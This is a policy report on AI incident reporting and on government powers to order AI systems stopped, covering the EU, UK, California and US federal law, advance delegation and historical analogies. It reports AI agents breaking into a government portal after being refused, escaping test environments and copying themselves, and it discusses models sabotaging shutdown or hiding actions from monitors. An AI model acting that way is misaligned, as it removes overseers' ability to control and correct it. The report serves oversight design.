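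The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, and the Super Intelligence Force is still reviewing the question. The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Much of the argument over it concerns the states, which Section 9(b) would stop from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on incident reporting, auditing and the disclosure of risks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress passed that wording before California acted, it would probably block the 48-hour deadline.

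Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November. Under what she calls "floor preemption", federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. California could then keep a shorter reporting deadline, but somebody would have to decide what counts as more protective. A state might, for example, demand a report within 24 hours but cover fewer incidents than the federal law. The bill has to start again in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take over the House, and its wording is already changing. Companies would find one national rule simpler to follow than several state ones, which has some value in an emergency. But if a weak national rule blocked stronger state ones, governments would learn less about incidents than they could.

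### A 24-hour notice to an agency that can coordinate

Most of these rules focus on getting a report to a public office. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, proposes giving that office a part in the response as well. A developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if needed.

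Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity training to attack an electricity network. Any later event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. If the developer found someone using the model to plan an attack on a substation, it would have to report this even if no power was lost.

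Developers and the agency would each name a contact person in advance. To report an incident, the developer would call a phone line or send a standard form to an address, both staffed around the clock. The form covers what happened, the effects and what the developer has done in response. Services Australia would have been much better off with this arrangement than with its public inbox.

In a blackout, the agency might bring together network companies and other agencies to speed up repairs. Once the danger was over, it could demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, then require developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega does not give it a general right to switch off a model during the incident, so another authority might still have to sign an order.

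Other dangerous industries already work to similar deadlines. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, laboratories must report an escaped organism to the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately. These comparisons make a 24-hour rule look practical, but an AI developer may first have to work out whether its agent did anything unusual, whereas a nuclear operator usually knows which alarm went off.

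Officials can be slow to decide even when they are notified promptly. By Ortega's figures, the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

The more serious gap is that Ortega wrote the proposal for publicly released models, whereas the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia incidents all happened during internal training or testing. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write national security cases for internal models too, and the events of 2026 make that extension look essential.

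Developers would also have a reason to claim as little as possible, since each claim would give them more to report. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The agency would then need enough experts to read the cases properly.

### Which reports should reach a leader

A broad duty to report could produce more warnings than anyone can use. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company told CNN that most of the activity it had examined so far involved routine research. Random Lengths News reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. If every such incident were reported to a president or prime minister, the leader's staff would soon stop reading the reports and could miss a dangerous one.

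This is a good argument against sending every report to a leader, but a weaker one against making companies report, because a specialist agency can receive hundreds of notices and pass on only a handful. In 2024 an American nuclear operator told its regulator that a backup containment system had been out of service for eight hours. Nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger, so there was no need to alert the president. Ortega's test should also limit the number of reports, because most odd behaviour by an AI system would not weaken a claim about national security.

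Governments can use an incident's severity to set the reporting deadline and, separately, to decide who receives the report. California's proposal and the EU code already give companies less time to report more dangerous incidents. The existing severity scales are less helpful for deciding who should be told. The Medicare case would have fallen far short of China's top-level threshold of 10 million people without power, water or travel. It might have qualified on the American scale because of its effect on public confidence. British officials could have treated its novelty and the press interest as reasons to consider a COBR meeting, however small the damage.

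Australia had a similar difficulty. Marles told the public that the impact was "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and he was probably right about the data. But the incident was also believed to be the first time an AI agent had broken into a government system on its own initiative. A scale that measures only damage would rank it below the theft of a laptop full of patient records, even though an agent that ignores one refusal may ignore others. Officials therefore need to grade what the behaviour suggests about the agent as well as the harm done.

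A sensible arrangement would send every report to one agency staffed day and night. The agency would alert the crisis committee if the developer could not confirm that it had stopped the agent, or if the same model was causing trouble in a second sector. It would alert the leader if ministers disagreed about stopping the model, if stopping it would interrupt an essential service, or if another government's systems were involved. These thresholds are a matter of judgement and no government has tested them, but an official could apply most of them within an hour, before anyone knows how much damage the agent has done.

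The agency should also be able to change a grade quickly. When OpenAI corrected its account of the credentials, the Australian prime minister already knew about the case. In a faster incident, a correction like that might be the first sign that the duty officer should have woken the prime minister the night before.

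## Who may order an AI system stopped

Developers generally contained their own agents in the 2026 incidents, so governments rarely had to insist. A government order to stop an agent matters when the developer refuses, hesitates or disputes the evidence. It can also help a willing developer, whose lawyers may want legal protection before it cuts off paying customers.

Few governments have a specific legal power to order an AI system stopped. The EU has one for models on its market, and politicians in California and Washington have proposed others. Elsewhere, officials would have to rely on laws on exports, electricity or data protection.

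### What a stop order has to settle

A stop order can be as narrow as one agent or as broad as a building full of computers.

| What the order stops | Who has to carry it out | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The firm using it, or the developer | Other agents built on the same model |
| Public access to a model | The developer, and any cloud company that resells the model | The developer's internal use, and copies that people have downloaded |
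| A training run | The developer | Every model already released |
| A data centre | Its owner | Copies of the model in other data centres |

Narrow orders do less damage, but officials need to know more to give them. To isolate the agent in the blackout, they would need to know which accounts it was using and whether it had started copies of itself. They could withdraw the whole model without knowing any of that, but hospitals would lose it too. Closing a data centre would also cut off customers who had never used the model.

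The law also has to set how much evidence officials need before they can order a system stopped. Requiring proof that harm has already occurred would prevent a minister from shutting down a business on a rumour, but it would also prevent anyone from acting on a developer's warning. A reasonable compromise would allow a short, narrow order on limited evidence and require more evidence to extend it. Such an order would need an end date, which the French prime minister's TikTok block lacked.

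### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

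The full procedure would probably take months, although the Act sets no overall time limit. The Commission's AI Office asks the developer for documents and, if these don't settle the matter, consults a board of national representatives and evaluates the model. It may then hold talks with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Before imposing a restriction, the Commission normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond.

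In an urgent case the Commission can move faster by acting first and hearing the developer as soon as possible afterwards. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission demands safety measures against a systemic risk, but does not explicitly require one before a withdrawal. A court would still expect evidence that the withdrawal was proportionate. The Commission could therefore act within days if its staff already knew the model well, but that would be too slow for an agent that was disconnecting substations minute by minute.

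The Act mostly excludes research and testing before release, so it is doubtful that the Commission could halt a training run or stop an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. A developer that had already released the model elsewhere in Europe would have a weaker claim to this exclusion.

National authorities supervise many of the products that companies build on these models. If an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority can order the company responsible to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority chooses. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the system from the national market. In the blackout, a national authority could therefore act against the grid agent while the Commission acted against the underlying model, and the two would have to avoid giving the developer contradictory instructions.

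National security remains each member state's own responsibility under the EU treaties, and the AI Act does not change that. A government that believed an agent threatened its security could use its own emergency law without waiting for the EU to act. However, its order would apply only within its borders, and a neighbouring government might think the same model safe.

The quickest European stop so far came from Italy's data protection authority, which ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a leak and the lack of age checks, among other problems. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making changes. The authority had to show a problem with personal data, which many dangerous AI systems would not have. But its order took effect immediately, and no minister had to sign it.

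### The United Kingdom

British ministers could use emergency regulations to stop an AI system, but the regulations would have to be drafted first. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience complains that the government lacks powers, and it is right to the extent that Britain has no ready-made order addressed to an AI developer.

Some narrower powers already exist. Under the Electricity Act 1989, the energy secretary can direct a licensed electricity company to take, or not take, a particular action to mitigate a civil emergency. The energy secretary must consult the company first, but this need not take long. In the blackout, this would be the obvious way to remove the agent from the grid. It would work even if the developer and its servers were abroad, but it would not help the banks using the same model.

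Under the Communications Act 2003, ministers can also direct the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a communications network or service when public safety or national security requires it. They might use this power to cut a data centre's connections. The power was designed for telecoms companies, though, and a chatbot is not obviously a communications service.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister give directions to regulated organisations, such as large data centres and firms that manage other companies' computers, when a threat to their systems endangers national security. This power could cover an AI agent breaking into British networks. Developing AI would not by itself bring a company under the power, and the power might not apply to a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because that might not threaten any computer system.

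Alex Sobel was talking about this bill when he complained about the missing red button. In May 2026 he backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI also supported it. The bill was still going through Parliament in July, according to Computer Weekly.

A power only to switch off data centres would be crude. Ministers would probably hesitate to use it if the model ran in a building that also processed hospital records. A power to direct the developer to revoke one customer's access would be less drastic, and ministers would be more likely to use it. For models that nobody in Britain controls, they would still need the electricity and communications powers, or emergency regulations.

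### California's proposal

California's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a stop order that would cover most of what the British and European powers leave out. No Californian official can issue such an order yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to help put "real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reports.

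The state could issue an order if a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat, such as a danger to people's lives or a major cyberattack. The developer would have the first duty to contain the problem. Officials would step in only if the developer could not or would not, and complete shutdown would be a last resort, according to Al Bayan. They would presumably have to try narrower measures first, such as disabling agents or restricting access, if these had a good chance of working.

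A company could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime. This would prevent a developer from running a dangerous model for weeks while the case is heard. But a mistaken order could do a lot of harm before a judge corrected it, so the state would need to be able to review its own decision within days.

It makes sense to leave containment to the developer at first, because its engineers know the system. But it is hard to decide when they have failed, since a company might report good progress every hour while the agent kept spreading. The legislature could set a short deadline, after which the state could act even if the company asked for more time.

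California's Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports under SB 53, so it would be a natural choice to collect the evidence. It would still need engineers who could judge whether a containment plan would work. It would also have to decide whether the threat was catastrophic, and a blackout in one city might not qualify if the legislature kept SB 53's threshold.

Developers would have to prepare procedures with their cloud providers for shutting down both training runs and models in use. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This preparation may be more valuable than a shutdown order, which achieves little if the company can't carry it out.

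The September order behind the report revived parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the technical ability to shut down a model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a later draft of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they had that ability.

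The report also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News. This power is closer to regulation than to emergency response. An official could use it to slow a research programme that looked dangerous, even if no agent had yet left its test environment.

A judge can also order a company to stop an activity while a case continues, but someone must first bring the case and persuade the judge. In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents months earlier.

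### Washington's voluntary framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but did not create a federal stop order. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, based on the models' ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

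The order expressly rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence for new models. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the White House reportedly edited the order to meet industry concerns. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so an official could still act if another law allowed it.

The administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that it was unclear which models it covered, or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. Even on a generous reading of the June order, the framework would be of little use in a blackout, because it applies to models awaiting release. It could help indirectly if the NSA's testers were already familiar with the model causing the trouble.

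Companies may treat a government request as an order. On 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The company described this as a short-term step toward wider release.

### Did the government order the Fable 5 suspension?

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American company had told officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States.

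Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 pm and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, and announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been able to help fix the problem.

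*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts that, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. The letter that followed was a binding order, but CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that it did not require a general public shutdown. The government ordered a partial suspension, and Anthropic made it complete because it saw no other way to obey, so it would be misleading to call the result voluntary.

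The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Sacks said the weakness enabled a cyber weapon. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told members of Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said the department's AI testing centre handled such assessments.

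The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology, or remote access to one as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

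Users of Fable 5 receive text and code from it, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The government might have argued that some of that output was controlled technology. But according to an objection published in the Harvard Law Review, the letter named the models and identified no controlled output. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court, claiming among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

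On 26 June Lutnick let selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The letter had shown that a cabinet secretary could get a model taken down in an evening without the president's signature. It had also disrupted a product used by hundreds of millions of people, on evidence the public could not check.

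Export controls would be poorly suited to a domestic emergency, because they restrict who can use a model, and an American can cause as much damage with a model as a foreigner can. If an American power company's AI agent caused a blackout and only Americans had access to the agent, a letter like Lutnick's might not require anyone to switch it off.

### A federal stop order on paper

Anthropic said during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Democratic congressman Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would be a version of such a law. It would let the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, issue a stop order. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need the president's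 permission.

The secretary could act if a model's unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The secretary could also act, whatever the damage, if a model sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor or pursued a goal its developer had not intended. The order would have to be proportionate. It could suspend one account or shut down the model, and the company would have to preserve the evidence and warn its users. Ignoring the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

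A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The secretary would have five days to answer the request, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order. The bill does not give the order an end date, so an official could leave it in force after the danger had passed unless the company or a court intervened.

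Lieu's definitions also exclude incidents that happen during structured testing. This is a large gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a cyber evaluation. Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into somebody else's computers, but it would be better to settle that in the bill than during an attack. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, so its supporters will probably have a chance to rewrite it.

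### If a state orders a stop and Washington objects

Suppose California adopts its proposal and orders a developer in San Francisco to withdraw a model, but the White House wants the model to stay available because the armed forces use it. A complaint from the president would not cancel California's order. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not by itself override state law, even to carry out an international ruling.

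A valid federal statute would override the state's order. Congress has not passed one that stops states from ordering AI shutdowns, but some members have tried to limit state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported. The draft would probably have covered an order to halt training, but it might not have covered an order to disconnect an agent already running in a power station, because that order concerns the use of AI rather than its development.

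In an emergency, the federal government could also ask a federal judge to suspend California's order within hours. California's rule that orders stay in force during a challenge would not prevent a suspension, since a state cannot take that power away from a federal court. The Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit by xAI, another AI developer, against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

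Much would depend on who was using the model. States generally cannot control the federal government's own operations, so an order that cut off a military system would be easy to challenge. California would have a stronger case if it cut off public access and left the Pentagon's service running. This would also be a sensible compromise if the agent causing harm had nothing to do with the armed forces.

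California could order an AI company to stop a model while the federal government orders it, under the Defense Production Act, to keep supplying that model. The federal order would prevail if it were valid. The Act also protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying orders under it, even if a court later finds those orders invalid. A cautious company would therefore probably obey the federal order and ask a judge to confirm that it could. Nevada's governor would have no say in either decision, even if the same model were disrupting hospitals there.

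### Models abroad and models already downloaded

A government can have a model stopped on servers abroad if the company that controls them is based in its own country. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for customers around the world within hours of a letter from the US government. A British minister who wanted an American model stopped would need the developer's cooperation or the US government's help. If both refused, the minister could block access from Britain and order British companies to disconnect the model from their systems. Some users would get round the block, but a power company that obeyed the order would regain control of its grid.

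These measures would not stop a foreign model from attacking Britain over the internet. Defenders could block the addresses it was using, change stolen passwords and isolate the systems under attack, as they do against human hackers, but a model with access to more servers could try again from another address.

Downloaded models are even harder to stop. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. By then the company had published the weights of its R1 model, so people could run it on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. A government can tell a website to stop offering the weights, but this only prevents new downloads from that site. There is no reliable list of people who already have a copy.

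The report behind California's proposal acknowledges this difficulty. Lieu's bill mostly avoids the difficulty because it covers only companies that offer models to others as a service and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a small firm running a downloaded model. A more general power over data centres might cover such a firm, but a cloud company may not know which models its customers are running, and someone with suitable hardware can run a model without using a cloud company.

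If a downloaded model were attacking the electricity network and nobody could find all the copies, the most useful order might be one from the energy minister telling the network operator to disconnect its control systems from the internet and run the substations by hand. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched to manual operation at some of its plants after a cyberattack in March 2019. An electricity operator could do the same only if it still had enough staff who knew how.

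## Speed and advance delegation

A network operator that can run its substations by hand still has to wait for an order to do so. If the energy minister wants the prime minister's agreement first, and the prime minister is on a plane, the AI agent could stay on the grid for several more hours. Advance delegation can avoid this wait by giving a lower official or an automatic mechanism permission, before any incident, to act under stated conditions. It helps only if getting the leader's approval causes the delay, and it is dangerous if acting by mistake would do more harm than waiting.

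### Where the time goes

Decision delay is the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until an order takes effect. It has five parts.

| Part of the delay | What has to happen | Effect of advance delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that the system is misbehaving | None |
| Verification | Engineers rule out a faulty sensor, a drill or a hoax | Shorter only if the conditions accept weaker evidence |
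| Escalation | The news reaches a person with the power to act | Much shorter |
| Decision | That person weighs the options and chooses | Shorter, because the official checks facts against a written list |
| Execution | Technicians carry out the order | Little, unless they have instructions ready |

In the Medicare case, most of the delay was in detection, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than delegation. Services Australia took the portal offline without waiting for a leader's permission. In the blackout, the operator would notice the trouble within minutes, but an argument over who may cut off the agent could cause most of the delay.

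Steps in the response can overlap. An official can phone the minister while engineers are still checking the sensors, which saves time without giving anyone new powers.

Companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. As one condition for an effective response, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists clear authority to take disruptive actions such as disabling an application or pausing a model's further training. A quick government decision won't help much if an engineer on the night shift needs three signatures to disable an agent.

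### Circuit-breakers and escalating measures

Gruetzemacher argues that the right kind of permission depends on whether a loss of control is accidental or adversarial. If trading agents at several energy companies cause wild swings in power flows by reacting to one another, cutting the connection between them ends the accident. He recommends circuit-breakers for such cases, which are automatic measures, set up beforehand, that operators can reset quickly once they understand the fault.

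A quick reset could fail against an adversarial system, which may have hidden copies of itself. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating measures, with people authorising each step. Harsher steps need approval from a higher level of government, and each step stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

He divides both kinds of measure into three classes of severity.

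| Class | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalating measures against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches and limits on how fast agents can act | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns across sectors; splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power; coordinated action with other countries |
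| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

Isolating the grid agent would be Class 0, which covers measures up to closing a single data centre. Closing a whole region of cloud servers would be Class 1. Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should move up a class when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the next class of measures would do. The rule is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both amounts of damage while the incident was still developing.

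Automatic circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe. Cutting power across a country would affect hospitals, water and food supplies, so Gruetzemacher wants very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level first. He allows an exception if an AI system has already destroyed people's ability to respond. Infrastructure operators who could not reach anyone in charge might then shut down by default. This exception needs great caution, because an ordinary communications failure could look the same to an operator.

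The scheme also depends on knowing whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell. At the bottom of the scale this may not matter much at first, because isolating one agent is useful either way, provided it is not reconnected automatically. He proposes that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis, which would give engineers time to look for signs of deliberate resistance.

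### An invented example

A simple calculation helps show when a duty officer should stop a system without asking the leader. All the numbers below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the alarm is real | 0.3 |
| H | Cost of each hour of delay if it is real | $20 million |
| T | Hours needed to ask the leader | 6 or 2 |
| s | Share of false alarms that the leader weeds out | 0.5 |
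| C | Cost of a wrongful stop | $100 million |

Assume too that the leader never blocks a true alarm. If the officer stops the system at once, the expected cost of error is (1 − p)C, the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the cost of a wrongful stop. If the officer asks first, the government risks the harm done while it waits, which is pHT on average, plus the cost of the false alarms that the leader fails to catch, (1 − s)(1 − p)C. Subtracting one from the other shows that delegation pays when

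pHT > s(1 − p)C.

With a six-hour wait, the left side is 0.3 × $20 million × 6, or $36 million. The right side is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 million, or $35 million, so delegation is slightly cheaper. With a two-hour wait, the left side falls to $12 million, and asking is much cheaper. The two sides are equal when the wait is five hours and 50 minutes.

The result changes if the hourly harm grows. Suppose the first hour costs $20 million and each later hour costs twice as much as the one before.

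| Wait | Expected cost of waiting, steady harm | Expected cost of waiting, doubling harm | Expected saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $12 million | $18 million | $35 million |
| 3 hours | $18 million | $42 million | $35 million |
| 6 hours | $36 million | $378 million | $35 million |

The break-even point is now between two and three hours. A delay that would be tolerable in a steady incident could do ten times as much harm if an agent keeps copying itself.

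The value of asking the leader also depends heavily on how well the leader checks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that routine approval without real scrutiny gives little protection, because reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. If a tired prime minister caught only one false alarm in ten, asking would save just $7 million, and delegation would be cheaper whenever the wait exceeded 70 minutes.

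The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. The case for delegation would be stronger if a leader might wrongly block a true alarm, and weaker if a stop might fail because the agent has copies elsewhere. Nobody has a long enough record of AI emergencies to know p, and at six hours the result is so close that lowering p from 0.30 to 0.29 reverses it. The model puts everything in dollars, including any deaths. It treats each alarm separately, although operators who had suffered several false stops might start ignoring the alarm.

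The biggest omission is a third option, stopping the system first and asking the leader afterwards. Suppose a wrongful stop lasts 24 hours, its $100 million cost accrues evenly, and the leader reviews it after six hours. Half of the wrongful stops would then end early, at a cost of $25 million each. The expected cost is about $44 million, compared with $70 million for stopping without review and $71 million for asking first. This works only if the stop is easy to reverse, and a hospital could suffer most of the harm in the first few minutes, before the leader reviews the decision.

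### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense* gives detailed times showing that most of the delay in responding to the hijackings was not spent waiting for authority to shoot. The attacks are therefore weaker evidence for advance delegation than they seem, even though Cheney's order to shoot down hijacked airliners came after the last of them had crashed.

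The headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, knew by 9:34 that hijackers had taken over United 93. At 9:49 a manager at the FAA's command centre told headquarters that somebody would have to decide whether to send fighters, probably within ten minutes. Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help. The air defence sector covering the north-eastern states first heard about the hijacking at 10:07, four minutes after the crash, so even a general with full authority to fire would not have known that there was a target.

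Witnesses said Cheney decided almost instantly, but his shoot-down order took at least 16 minutes to reach the air defence sector, at 10:31. Commanders there did not pass it to their pilots over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. Meanwhile, an Air National Guard general had sent up other fighters at the Secret Service's request, outside the normal chain of command. Pilots who took off from 10:42 onward had permission to fire at their own discretion. Bush and Cheney told the 9/11 Commission that they had not known about these aircraft.

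Asking a leader did little to filter out false alarms that morning. At about 10:30 Cheney authorised an attack on another aircraft, reportedly five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. He had only a minute or two and the same bad information as everyone around him, so he did not catch the false alarm. In that case s, the model's term for the share of false alarms a leader catches, was zero.

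FAA staff did much better with orders they could reverse. A manager at the command centre asked about halting departures nationwide, and while executives discussed it, the centre ordered the halt at 9:25. At 9:42 its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft in the air to land, and about 4,500 did so without incident. If he had overestimated the threat, passengers would have lost a day, whereas a mistaken shoot-down would have killed them.

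The law on who could order a shoot-down was less clear than people later assumed. The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* reported that only the president had previously been able to authorise one, but 9/11 Commission staff suggested in a preliminary 2003 memo that commanders below the president might already have had the authority. The rules seemed to be written for an attack from abroad, and at 10:26 regional headquarters was still telling one sector that peacetime rules applied. A rule allowing officials to stop "a cyberattack" could make them hesitate in the same way if an American company's AI agent were doing the damage.

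Later that month Bush gave two Air Force generals permission to order a shoot-down on their own authority. Spokesmen quoted in the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001) described this as a last resort, for when a plane threatened American lives and there was no time to consult anyone higher. "If there's time, we'd still go to the president," General Ralph Eberhart said, according to Time's *Bush*. The permission addressed a real problem, but it would not have made up for the FAA's failure to call the military.

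### Trading halts

American stock exchanges halt trading automatically at exact thresholds. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains that a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 pm. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. If the price of a single share reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. None of these halts needs the president's approval, and a mistaken pause delays trading by only a few minutes.

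Longer and broader trading suspensions require higher approval. Under *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*, the SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten business days on its own. To suspend all trading for up to 90 days, it must wait for the president to confirm that he does not object. A Justice Department lawyer concluded in the *Memorandum Opinion for the Deputy Counsel to the President* (1982) that the president could delegate this decision to the Treasury secretary. The law thus matches the level of authority to the likely damage, much as Gruetzemacher proposes for AI.

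Setting the thresholds for halting stock trading took a long time. Before February 2013 they were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in a different index, according to the SEC. Bauguess, a financial economist, thought the triggers had been too tight in October 1997 and too loose in the "flash crash" of May 2010. Everyone could at least agree on the level of the index, but AI has no equivalent number, and engineers could disagree for hours about whether an agent's behaviour had crossed a threshold.

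A known threshold can also change people's behaviour. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) feared that investors would rush to sell before a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. The breaker closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended it. The narrow gap between the two thresholds probably encouraged panic.

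The American trading halts of March 2020 went better. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the four halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation is an industry body judging its own members' rules, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reaches a similar conclusion overall, even though prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed.

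### Reactors and nuclear weapons

A nuclear reactor shuts itself down when measurements such as power or pressure leave the safe range. Control rods go into the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods up, so they fall if the electricity fails. Gruetzemacher wants AI circuit-breakers to work the same way, disconnecting by default if they malfunction. Reactors typically measure each quantity with several sensors and require at least two to agree, so one faulty instrument does not cause a shutdown.

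Operators can also shut a reactor down by hand without asking a minister. In an emergency, American rules even let a licensed senior operator approve a step that breaks the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it. This delegates authority in advance to someone on site who has passed exams on the system, and few governments have anyone comparable for AI.

Stopping a system quickly isn't always safe. When the earthquake struck Fukushima in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically, as designed. But their fuel still produced heat, and all three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems. Similarly, an electricity network could fail if officials removed an AI agent before anyone was ready to take over its work. The EU AI Act refers to stopping a system "in a safe state", but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this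 is a design duty for providers, and that no authority can order a running system into that state.

Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and the officers who receive the order check that it is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. A missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, leaving the president perhaps ten minutes or less to decide. The United States deals with this mainly by keeping the president within reach. A military aide carrying the launch plans travels with him everywhere.

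A mistaken launch would do so much harm that a delay of minutes is worth accepting even when the alarm looks convincing. In November 1979 the computers of the North American air defence command displayed a large Soviet attack after someone fed a training exercise into them. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack and stood down within minutes, whereas an automatic response could have killed millions of people.

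The United States has delegated even the use of nuclear weapons in advance. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave certain commanders permission to use them if an attack left them unable to reach him. Without that permission, an enemy could have prevented retaliation by killing the president or cutting his communications. The arrangement protected against this but increased the danger that an isolated commander would misread events.

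For AI, the aide is probably a better example to follow than Eisenhower's permission. A government could keep a draft stop order ready and an official on duty who can reach the leader at any hour. In the worked example, cutting the wait from six hours to two removes the case for delegation, whether the harm is steady or doubles every hour.

### The case for delegation

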